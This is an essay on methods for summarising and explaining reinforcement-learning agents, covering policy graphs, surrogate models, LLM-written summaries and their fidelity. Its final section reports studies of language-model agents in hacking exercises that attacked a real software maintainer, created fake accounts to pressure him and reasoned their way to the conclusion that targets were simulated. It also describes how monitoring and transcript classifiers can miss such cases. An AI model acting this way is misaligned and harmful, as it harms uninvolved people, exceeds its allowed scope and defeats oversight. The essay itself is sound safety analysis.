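That doesn't always follow from the paper's algorithm. The agent makes item 3 only when it has item 4, so every state in that node includes item 4. A feature that never varies within a group has an importance of zero, so the algorithm never splits on it, and item 4 would be missing from the explanation. To be correct, the explanation must also list the features that all the node's states share, as another of the paper's examples does.

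Topin and Veloso tested the method on versions of this task with 15 items and 32,768 states. Graphs built from a tenth of the unfinished states correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, and graphs built from 80% of them did so 98.7% of the time. The graphs also predicted the agent's later actions perfectly when each action had only one possible result. When results involved chance, predictions became gradually less accurate for actions further ahead. Topin and Veloso think this is because each arrow's probability is an average over the states in its node, which may not be right for any one of them. The paper has no results from human readers, though a user study was under way.

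### Adding words to the graph

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, wanted graphs that people without technical knowledge could read. A user first supplies simple statements about the task, such as "moving right slowly". The system then records up to 500 of the agent's steps and arranges the states in a tree, with a few large groups near the top and many small ones further down. It chooses the level of the tree with the lowest total of

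value error + average entropy of actions + α × number of nodes

The value error measures how badly the graph predicts the rewards the agent expects. The entropy measures how mixed the actions are within each node. The constant α sets the penalty for each extra node.

Each node's label combines the statements that are true of more than a set share of the node's states, so a label can be false of the state a reader is interested in. Some labels also convey very little. One label for an agent that balances a pole on a cart describes the cart as moving "either left or right".

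The arrows show how often the agent takes each action in a node, which leaves its behaviour in a single state ambiguous. If a node shows 70% "brake" and 30% "accelerate", the agent may choose at random with those probabilities in every state in the node, or it may always brake in 70% of the states and always accelerate in the rest.

The main example is Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill. The graph shows the agent rocking back and forth to build up speed. A reader who looks up the node for a car high on the left slope sees that the agent stops accelerating there, and can work out from the arrows that the car will roll down fast enough to reach the top on the other side. The graph explains an action by showing what usually happens next, but the reader has to infer that this is why the agent took it.

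*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes the user study in more detail. The researchers showed each of 163 people one of three still images of the car. Those with a graph picked the node they thought matched the image. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would do next. They tested CAPS, Topin and Veloso's method, and a graph method that Zahavy and colleagues published in 2016.

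| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Both papers' abstracts give 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest. The advantage is large either way. Much of it may come from the labels, because neither of the other graphs had any text describing its nodes, so the study can't show whether CAPS also groups states better. The study tested whether people could find an action on a graph, which they could do without knowing why the agent took it, and even if the graph were wrong about the agent.

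In a second study, Liu and colleagues added the estimated risk of failure and the number of steps remaining to each node, and let students ask "what if" questions. Nearly all the students could say what the agent would do at a given node. After using the tool, 48% were more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent and 18% were less confident. For a simpler grid task, the figures were 29% and 20%. The abstract says confidence rose for 68.2%, which doesn't match either result. The study had no comparison group.

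### Marking the states an agent passes through

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) groups states by where the agent goes rather than by what it does. The method first finds the most probable route between each pair of states under the agent's policy, by giving each step of probability p a length of −log p and finding the shortest route. It then groups states that have probable routes between them. Within each group, it picks out strategic states, which lie on many of the routes leaving the group and are far from one another.

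Suppose two rooms of 20 cells each are joined by a door, which is one of the left room's cells, and the policy can take the agent from any cell on the left to any cell on the right. The door lies partway along the route from each of the other 19 left cells to each of the 20 right cells, which makes 380 routes. A corner that the agent never crosses on its way out lies partway along none of them.

In a game with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. A reader can see the overall strategy as a series of doors leading to the goal, and explain a single step to the left by the door it leads to. However, the agent may not be aiming for the door, since it has to go through one to leave the room whatever its goal. The explanation is more informative when there are two doors and the algorithm ranks the agent's preferred door first.

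Larger games have too many states for this, so the system covers only those within six or eight steps of a chosen starting point. The explanation is local, but Luss and colleagues tested whether it could reveal an agent's general goal. They trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pacman and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw ten explanations from this method and ten from VIPER, which fits a decision tree to the policy, and answered "eat", "hunt" or "unclear" for each.

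The researchers received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. Participants were significantly more accurate with strategic states than with VIPER (p = 0.01). They found fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. This is good evidence that a local explanation can help people recognise a general goal. But each agent had only one goal, so participants could safely generalise from a single scene. People who reasoned the same way about an agent that hunts in some situations and eats in others could easily be wrong. Participants also didn't have to explain any particular move.

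### A separate rule for each region

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the state space into Voronoi regions, each containing the states closer to its reference point than to any other region's. The algorithm starts with one region and fits a linear rule to the agent's actions there. Where a rule's average error becomes too large, the algorithm adds a reference point, which creates a new region with its own rule. It merges neighbouring regions whose rules are similar.

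In one test, an agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. Its goal is in the corner near (0, 0), and there is a pit in the middle, where x and y are both between 0.4 and 0.6. The surrogate has 13 regions. For the overall view, a plot of arrows shows which way the surrogate moves from each position.

To explain one action, she uses the rule for that region. The region around (0.583, 0.303), below the pit, has this rule:

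horizontal movement = −0.290x − 0.470y − 0.855

vertical movement = 0.103x − 3.580y + 0.991

At x = 0.58 and y = 0.30, the horizontal result is −1.16 and the vertical result is −0.02. The game limits each to between −1 and 1, and a value of 1 moves the agent by 0.1, so the agent moves left as fast as it can and stays at almost the same height. If it were closer to the pit, at y = 0.38, the vertical result would be −0.31 and it would also move down, away from the pit. Readers can see from the large coefficient, −3.580, that vertical movement in this region depends mostly on height. Neither kind of graph explains a single action this precisely.

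The explanation can also be precisely wrong. The region around (0.425, 0.568) has this rule for vertical movement:

vertical movement = −0.281x − 0.967y − 0.702

At x = 0.50 and y = 0.65, just above the pit, the result is −1.47, which the game limits to −1. The surrogate moves down to y = 0.55 and falls in. Deproost and colleagues found that the surrogate failed to avoid the pit from "several important states". They made 85 surrogates of the same agent. These surrogates averaged 12.7 points per run, compared with the agent's 16.6. More than one in eight of their runs were unusually bad, averaging −8.0. Only 2.4% of the agent's runs were outliers, and those averaged 8.4.

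The surrogates for Mountain Car did slightly better than the agent, averaging 93.53 points against its 93.48. The best of them had 32 regions. This helps anyone who wants to replace the agent with something simpler, but a surrogate that earns more than the agent must sometimes act differently. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) prioritises agreement with the agent by adding a term for it to the reward that guides the surrogate's training.

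Deproost and colleagues had no human participants in their study, and they acknowledge that the borders between regions are hard to interpret. A reader can't tell from a rule alone whether it applies to a given state, and has to compare the state's distances from all the reference points or let software do it.

### How an average hides errors

The failures around the pit illustrate the main objection to using one surrogate for both purposes. In a hypothetical example, a driving agent takes 10,000 steps, 500 of them dangerous, and a surrogate chooses the same action as the agent in 95% of all steps.

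| Type of step | Number | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| Dangerous | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

This surrogate is quite an accurate summary of how the agent usually drives. But in dangerous moments, 62% of the time, a reader who uses it to explain the agent's behaviour will be explaining an action the agent didn't take.

It could be worse. If F is the overall fidelity and d is the share of dangerous steps, the lowest possible fidelity in those steps is

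max(0, (F − (1 − d)) / d)

With F = 0.95 and d = 0.05, the guaranteed fidelity in the dangerous steps is zero, because all 500 errors could be in those steps. To guarantee 90% fidelity there from the overall figure alone, a developer would need an overall fidelity of 99.5%.

Errors don't have to cluster this way. A simple rule such as "brake when something is close" might work better in danger than in ordinary traffic. But rare states contribute little to the average error, so correcting mistakes in them barely improves the fit. The best action may also change sharply over a short distance, as it does near the edge of the pit, and simple models approximate such changes poorly.

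High fidelity doesn't guarantee a correct reason for the agent's action either. As in the earlier brake-light example, a surrogate can match the agent in every recorded state while responding to a different feature.

### Checking the states that matter

One remedy is to report fidelity separately for different kinds of state. The CAPS papers give only an average for each task. They already measure fidelity over about 2,000 steps and outline the nodes where the agent's choice is most definite, using a measure from Huang and colleagues' work on critical states. Printing the fidelity beside each outlined node would take little extra work. If 5% of the steps were dangerous, those 100 or so steps would be enough for a rough estimate of fidelity in dangerous states.

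*DreamTest* (2026) uses a surrogate of the simulator to look for situations in which an agent fails. It measures separately how well the surrogate reproduces the agent's actions, the course of each run and when the run ends, but it doesn't break fidelity down by region.

Another remedy is to give important states more weight when fitting the surrogate. VIPER does this, basing the weights on much the same gap between the best and worst Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses. The summary may become only slightly less faithful. If the surrogate in the table were right in all 500 dangerous steps but still made 500 errors overall, its fidelity in ordinary steps would fall only from 98% to 94.7%. But weights based on the agent's own Q-values will be too low in states whose importance the agent has not learned.

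The choice of score also matters. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) train robots to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to states where a small error could ruin the task. They score each state by training an adversary that slightly alters the robot's actions and estimating how much this raises the risk of failure. When a robot picks up a hammer, the score is highest just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. The gap between the best and average Q-values peaks later. Weighting states by the new score made the robots more successful. The weighting was meant to improve the robots rather than explain them, but developers could also use it to fit a surrogate's linear rules.

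For a single state, the developer still has the original agent, so software can also compare its action with the surrogate's before showing an explanation, and warn the reader if they differ. This would catch the wrong actions in the table, but not cases where the surrogate picks the right action for the wrong reason.

### How many parts a reader can use

None of these studies establishes how many nodes or regions people can handle, and the task seems to matter as much as the number. Topin and Veloso built graphs for tasks with between 32 and about 1.07 billion states, and the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. But a graph can be tiny relative to the task and still be too big to read. In the Luss study, people called more than a quarter of VIPER's explanations unclear, even though each had only five rules.

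The 13 regions in the pit game require 26 formulas, one per region for horizontal movement and one for vertical. The formulas and reference points together contain 104 numbers. Few people could work out the strategy from these numbers. An arrow plot can show it, but only because the state has two dimensions. Someone asking about one action needs only two of the formulas, provided software finds the right region.

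Merging states makes the model easier to read as a whole but its explanation of any one state less exact, so reading the whole model calls for a smaller size than explaining a single state. Liu and colleagues found that larger CAPS graphs predicted expected rewards better and had more clear-cut actions in each node. They also compared how well people understood graphs of several sizes. The size their formula chose best balanced understanding with clear-cut actions, but they tested this only on Mountain Car.

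The CAPS tree contains coarse and fine versions of the same groups, so software could show a reader a small graph of the overall strategy and open a more detailed branch when she asks about a state. In the comparison of graph methods, each person saw only one graph.

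## Summaries written by language models (2025 to 2026)

A sentence can describe a habit that would take several graph nodes or clips to show. Admoni and colleagues turned to text because clips show only fragments of behaviour, leaving viewers to work out what the agent is aiming for, how it adapts and when it fails. In their system, SySLLM, a large language model analyses records of many episodes (complete attempts at a task) and describes the patterns in them. Unlike clips, the resulting summary doesn't show readers the evidence for its interpretation.

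### From recorded steps to a page of text

SySLLM first captions every step using simple rules, which turn the agent's observation into a description, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and its action into a phrase, such as "move forward". It stores both captions with the reward so far and the episode number. Admoni and colleagues recorded 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and five much longer ones for each agent in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft.

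The language model is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by 2026. It receives the captions and a prompt that describes the task and lists what to look for, including recurring patterns, success rates, how far the agent can see and how much its behaviour varies. It has no access to the agent's Q-values or neural network, so any reason it gives for an action is a guess based on what the agent observed and did.

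If the records are too long for the model to process at once, SySLLM splits them into parts, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. It repeats this until everything fits.

The model's wording changes from one attempt to the next, so SySLLM asks for K candidate summaries and picks one. A second model converts each candidate Tᵢ into a list of numbers, φ(Tᵢ), that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then measures how far each candidate is from the average of them all:

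dᵢ = ‖ φ(Tᵢ) − c ‖, where c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ)

It ranks the candidates by this distance and picks the one whose rank is closest to K/2. If four candidates have distances of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.40, it picks the second. Admoni and colleagues wanted a compromise between candidates near the average, which capture broad patterns, and those further away, which contain more detail. But the rule compares the candidates only with one another, not with the records, so if three of the four contain the same invented claim, the chosen one probably will too.

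### Checking the text against experts

Admoni and colleagues summarised nine agents, seven in MiniGrid and two in Crafter. To assess the summaries, they asked six graduate students who research reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of an agent and write their own summary, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims. Recall is the share of a student's claims that the model's summary covered. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the student had also made or accepted when asked. A partial match counted as half.

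| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: Unlock, goal-directed | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| MiniGrid: Unlock, short-sighted | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MiniGrid: Dynamic Obstacles | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MiniGrid: Lava Gap | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| MiniGrid: Red-Blue Doors | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MiniGrid: Crossing | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Crafter: resource collector | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Crafter: random | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Both measures average 0.84. Five of the 16 unrounded scores are below 0.8, although Admoni and colleagues describe the scores as consistently above it. The ninth agent, which acted at random in the Unlock task, has no scores. The experts disagreed about what was worth mentioning. The summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

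Precision measures whether experts found a claim believable after watching two minutes of video. The experts couldn't have known whether a habit was consistent over 50 episodes. The researchers had the full records but compared claims only with overall statistics. For example, they cited the goal-directed agent's 93% success rate to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent could succeed just as often without that habit.

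Some of the text was wrong. All the experts rejected a claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Readers can spot other errors without being experts. According to its summary, the goal-directed agent earned "near-maximal cumulative rewards", but its average reward was 0.73 and the maximum is close to 1. The full summary, which Admoni and colleagues print in a 2025 version of the paper, also refers to 70 episodes instead of 50, apparently because the prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode.

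The same summary reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck, and the closest it comes to mentioning failure is the phrase "when successful". If the agent failed 7% of the time, as it did in the larger test reported in 2026, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 episodes was less than 3%. A developer who relied on this summary would not learn what the agent's failures looked like.

### Preference and performance

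In the study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips as a guide to the agent's overall behaviour. Participants also rated the text higher on all eight scales, which covered qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. But they had watched the agent for two minutes before seeing either summary, so the clips showed them more of the agent's behaviour, while the text added an interpretation and some statistics. Printing a few statistics beside the clips might have narrowed the gap.

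Admoni and colleagues write that people who read the text identified agents "equally well or better" than people who saw clips. Their results don't support "better", and they support "equally well" only weakly, because a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the two formats are equally good. The estimated difference favoured one format for two of the agents and the other format for the third. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had seen clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

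Participants' comments suggest that some of them mistook a description of the agent's habits for an explanation of them. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners in the video and wrote that "the summary explains why". Another thought the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But SySLLM never examined the agent's code or network. The study does not show how many participants made this mistake, because none of them had to explain or predict an individual action.

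### Sentences that work as rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, let a language model do much less. It only turns a reader's question, such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?", into a database query that finds the relevant steps. Ordinary software writes the answer:

1. For each feature of the state, it trains a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone. The points where the tree splits become the boundaries between levels such as low, medium and high. An expert can set the boundaries instead. The paper calls the functions that assign these levels predicates.
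2. It replaces the numbers in each state with levels and groups similar states into clusters.
3. In each cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover a chosen share of the states. Terra and colleagues settled on 70%.
4. It writes down every feature that has the same level in all the combinations it kept, joining these features with "and" and the clusters with "or".

Here is an invented cluster of 100 states in which a driving agent braked:

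| States | Car ahead | Speed | Pedestrian nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Close | High | No |
| 25 | Close | Low | No |
| 15 | Far | Low | Yes |

The first two rows cover 85% of the states, so the software drops the third. Its answer is "I brake when the car ahead is close and no pedestrian is nearby." That is true of most of the braking, but it leaves out the cases where a pedestrian is nearby and could suggest that the agent doesn't brake for pedestrians. Keeping every state wouldn't help. No feature has the same level in all three rows, so the software would have nothing to write.

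This may explain why the text matched the agent's actions less often when Terra and colleagues kept all the states instead of 70%, with accuracy falling from 67.4% to 63.1%. They conclude that rare states are probably outliers. But including rare states also makes each condition vaguer, which would lower accuracy even if those states were very important.

To check the text against the agent, the researchers convert the text back into rules. Each condition counts as a vote for its action, weighted by how often the two occurred together, and the rules choose the action with the highest total. If no condition fits a state, the rules use the nearest one. The researchers then measure how often the rules choose the same action as the agent and how well the rules perform in the agent's place.

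The best rules for Mountain Car matched the agent's action 93.7% of the time and could complete the task. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, and in LunarLander, the rules failed because they gave the wrong action in a few critical states. The researchers used the same roughly 10,000 recorded steps to write the text and measure its accuracy, so the text might match the agent less well on new runs.

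The rules' performance was also a poor guide to how accurately they described the agents. In tests, agents that adjust the antennas of mobile phone base stations earned an average reward of 0.554 per step. Rules with only two levels for each feature earned 0.544 but matched the agents' actions 70% of the time. Rules with six levels earned 0.505 and matched 80% of the time. A developer who wanted a simple replacement for the agents would therefore choose the two-level rules, even though the six-level rules would be more useful for understanding them.

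No one tested whether people could follow the answers, and they may find it difficult. Going from two levels to six raised the average number of conditions across the four tasks from about 15 to 21, and one condition in the antenna example involves five features.

### "Usually" and "in this case"

Terra and colleagues point out that people may assume the same action will always follow when a condition holds. Their sample answers try to prevent this by putting a percentage after each condition, such as 19.31%, but the percentage has no label. It could mean either of these:

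share of the action's steps = N(condition and action) / N(action)

share of the condition's steps = N(condition and action) / N(condition)

Suppose an agent tilts an antenna up 1,000 times. A certain condition holds in 200 steps, and the agent tilts up in 150 of them. Only 15% of the upward tilts happen when the condition holds, but when it does, the agent tilts up 75% of the time. Someone asking what the agent will do now needs the 75% figure, and could badly misjudge the agent if the text gave her the 15% figure instead.

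SySLLM's summaries mostly describe frequency with words such as "consistently", "frequently" and "occasionally", so a reader can't tell whether "consistently" means all 50 episodes or 40 of them. Language models may also choose words that are too strong. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, stated findings more broadly than the source in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. These figures may not apply to newer models or to records of agents, but a summary of an agent could overgeneralize in a similar way by leaving out "in three episodes", as a medical summary might leave out "in this trial".

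### Explaining one action in words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain individual actions in text. They fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour and trace the path for one state through it. They put the rules along that path into a prompt, and a language model turns them into a short explanation of the action. Like any surrogate, the tree may not match the agent's behaviour.

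They tested this on simulated rescue teams in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers had programmed the teams, so they knew the true reason for every action. Some teams explored all the rooms before rescuing anyone, and some walked a fixed route and ignored everything else. The table shows results for GPT-4, including an "ambiguous" test in which an exploring team's action would also have made sense for a team that rescued victims as it found them. In the last two columns, the model used its explanation to predict the next action and the reason for it.

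| What the model received | Exploring team, ambiguous action: strategy correct | Fixed route: strategy correct | Fixed route: next action correct | Fixed route: reason correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Sample of states and actions | 0% | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

Without the path, the model assumed that a rescue team would try to rescue people, and examples of the team's behaviour hardly changed this assumption. SySLLM also relies on recorded steps, so its summaries may contain the same kind of assumption, although 50 whole episodes are much stronger evidence than a small sample. SySLLM did recognise that its random agents had no strategy.

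The fixed-route results also show that a correct prediction doesn't require a correct reason. The model inferred from the sample of steps that the team kept moving north and south, so it often predicted the next move, but it never identified why the team moved that way.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. People did significantly better with explanations based on the path than with explanations based on sampled steps or with none. Yet they didn't significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on sampled steps. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but that they still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

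Participants also marked anything that seemed false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to where the model had invented something. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that people can spot some inventions, but developers have no reason here to rely on readers to catch them. Basing the text on the path is safer than relying on readers, because it considerably reduced the number of inventions.

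*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) deals with a different weakness, explanations that merely restate the decision. It trains a language model to explain a decision without seeing it, so the explanation has to include something about the situation. But a reader might work out the action from such an explanation even if the agent had acted for another reason.

### Rare acts that leave no trace in the text

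For the driving agent that comes close to a collision in 50 of 10,000 steps, the sentence "The agent keeps a safe distance from other cars" would be right 99.5% of the time but would leave out the danger. SySLLM's prompt makes this kind of omission likely because its first instruction is to identify recurring patterns. The prompt also covers notable inconsistencies, but not the most serious mistakes. When long records are summarised in several rounds, the reader learns about a single crash only if every round includes it.

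Research on other long documents suggests that this risk is real. *Gavel* (2026) found that summaries of long legal cases by leading models were worst at covering rare items such as settlement terms, which appear in only eight of the 100 cases. Going through each case in sections and filling in a checklist raised recall by an average of 28 percentage points over the summaries. Developers could similarly check each episode for collisions, near-collisions and failed tasks, but they would have to think of the checklist items in advance.

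Omissions are also harder to notice than false claims because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source but not the summary, then measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability hardly falls, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. A developer could change "the car hit a cyclist" to "the car passed a cyclist" in the record of one episode and check whether the probability falls. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, not on agents, and describe it as one signal to use alongside others.

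### Tying sentences to episodes

SySLLM stores the number of every episode, but its sample summary doesn't cite any of them. In the 2025 version, Admoni and colleagues propose adding clips from the records to illustrate each pattern, partly to discourage invented claims, but they haven't built this. It would be harder for long records, because in the last round the model works only from earlier summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify invented content. They tried several ways of bringing the source back in, including citations to it, and got better summaries of legal and narrative texts than with merging alone.

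Once a claim is specific enough, software can check it. *QUACK* (2026) checks statements that agents in a deception game make about where they and others have been. A program extracts each claim, with its subject, place and time, and compares it with the game's log without using a language model. A person who reviewed 200 claims agreed with the system on 199. The same approach could have caught SySLLM's wrong number of episodes. It wouldn't work for a claim that an agent "prioritises" something unless someone first decided what in the log would count as prioritising.

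*TalkToAgent* puts its written answer next to the chart it describes, so readers can check one against the other. Terra and colleagues' sentences would be even easier to trace, because each condition can be used to search the database. In the antenna example, the search would return all 200 steps in which the condition held, including the 50 in which the agent did something else. A reader could see that the agent tilts up three times out of four, then open the step she asked about to see whether it was an exception. If it was, she still wouldn't know from the search why the agent had made it.

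## Reports on language-model agents that pair rates with single cases (2025 to 2026)

Language models can also act as agents. Such an agent receives a task in words, writes its reasoning, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and repeats the process, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Researchers call the resulting text a transcript.

The importance scores behind HIGHLIGHTS don't work for language-model agents, because a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, not a Q-value for each action, and its possible actions include any command it can type. Reports on these agents usually give a rate, such as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and quote a few passages beside it. The rate serves as the summary, while the passages serve as examples and, where they include the agent's reasoning, as local explanations.

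### From millions of transcripts to one passage

Researchers first have to find the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

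Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test, because a search that misses a quarter of such incidents would still find all four 32% of the time.

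The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

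The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran that exercise, has released two open-source tools for working with transcripts. Inspect Scout analyses them, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is a similar tool.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, show how AISI's researchers got from transcripts to rates and quotations in a set of simulated hacking exercises:

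1. They divided an attack on an outsider into five stages, from investigating the target to trying to deliver malicious code.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 5, classified each transcript.
3. The researchers counted the transcripts that reached each stage.
4. They took quotations from a small random sample of the passages that the classifier had flagged.

Access to the transcripts matters most when a behaviour is rare. Opus 5 reached the last stage in 1% of 500 runs, or about five transcripts. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of 300 runs, or one transcript. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100, its mistakes could account for both figures, but a person could check by reading the roughly six flagged transcripts. Mythos 5's rate was 60%, so a few mistakes would hardly change it.

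### Replaying one incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In the most serious case the team found, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were simulated. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

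Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the attack. When a transcript gets too long for the model to process, the system routinely condenses it into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then edited it to change what the agent appeared to have learned.

They wrote 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and tested versions of the summary with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 of them. They resumed the task from each version for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced a fake result for every command, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran each of ten models 25 times on each version, for 225 runs per model.

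The original summary was misleading because it repeated the word "persona" as a description of real people. The researchers corrected this in every version, so even the runs without clarifications began with a more accurate account than the agent had produced in July. Anyone who read the original summary instead of the transcript could have made the same mistake as the agent.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs (95% confidence interval 86% to 100%). When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (3% to 31%).

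### What the replays revealed

In the original transcript, Mythos 5 appears to have attacked the maintainer because it had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. If that were the whole reason, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Neither the transcript nor the rate of nine in 43 can test this, because neither shows what would have happened if the agent had known more.

The replays make the simple explanation doubtful, but they don't prove that Mythos 5 knowingly attacked a real person. It answered the questions in one copy of the run and acted in another, where it could have concluded again that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this by questioning it after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated.

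Opus 5 classified the results of the agent's commands in those runs as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 cases, as neutral in six, and as evidence for a link in one. The mistake therefore seems to have resulted partly from pursuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the training is indirect.

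The design may also have encouraged the agent to continue, because the edited summaries still listed next steps for the attack alongside the reasons not to take them. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that instructions about scope would normally come from the developer or user, not from a summary.

The 25 out of 25 is also easy to misread as the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people. The replays began with an attack already under way, so they measured only the second part of this product:

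overall rate = share of runs that reach this point × share that continue from it

If 2% of runs reached this point and all of them continued, the overall rate would be 2%. A reader who saw only the replay result could overestimate it fiftyfold.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, but no attack on an outsider was under way. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

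| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
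| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might start attacking if the obstacles disappeared. In the replays, GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 never did. The results of the two tests probably differ partly because the replays gave these models an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun. The replays also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, whereas the table counts only attempts to deliver the code.

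The low rates for newer Anthropic models may not mean that they are safer. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and might act differently without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different problem, which is that in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

### The agent's own account

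The explanation closest to an agent's action is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the replays, this reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model continued the attack, depending on the model. In the rest of those runs, a reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the risk of harm affected the decision.

The reason an agent gives for its actions can be misleading. Anthropic reports that in one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's system for checking transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the run, because the reasoning made the actions seem acceptable.

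Sometimes researchers see only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by another model. In the replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model. The original incident transcript also contained one. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the model writing the summaries, but a reader could easily think that the agent itself had objected to the attack.

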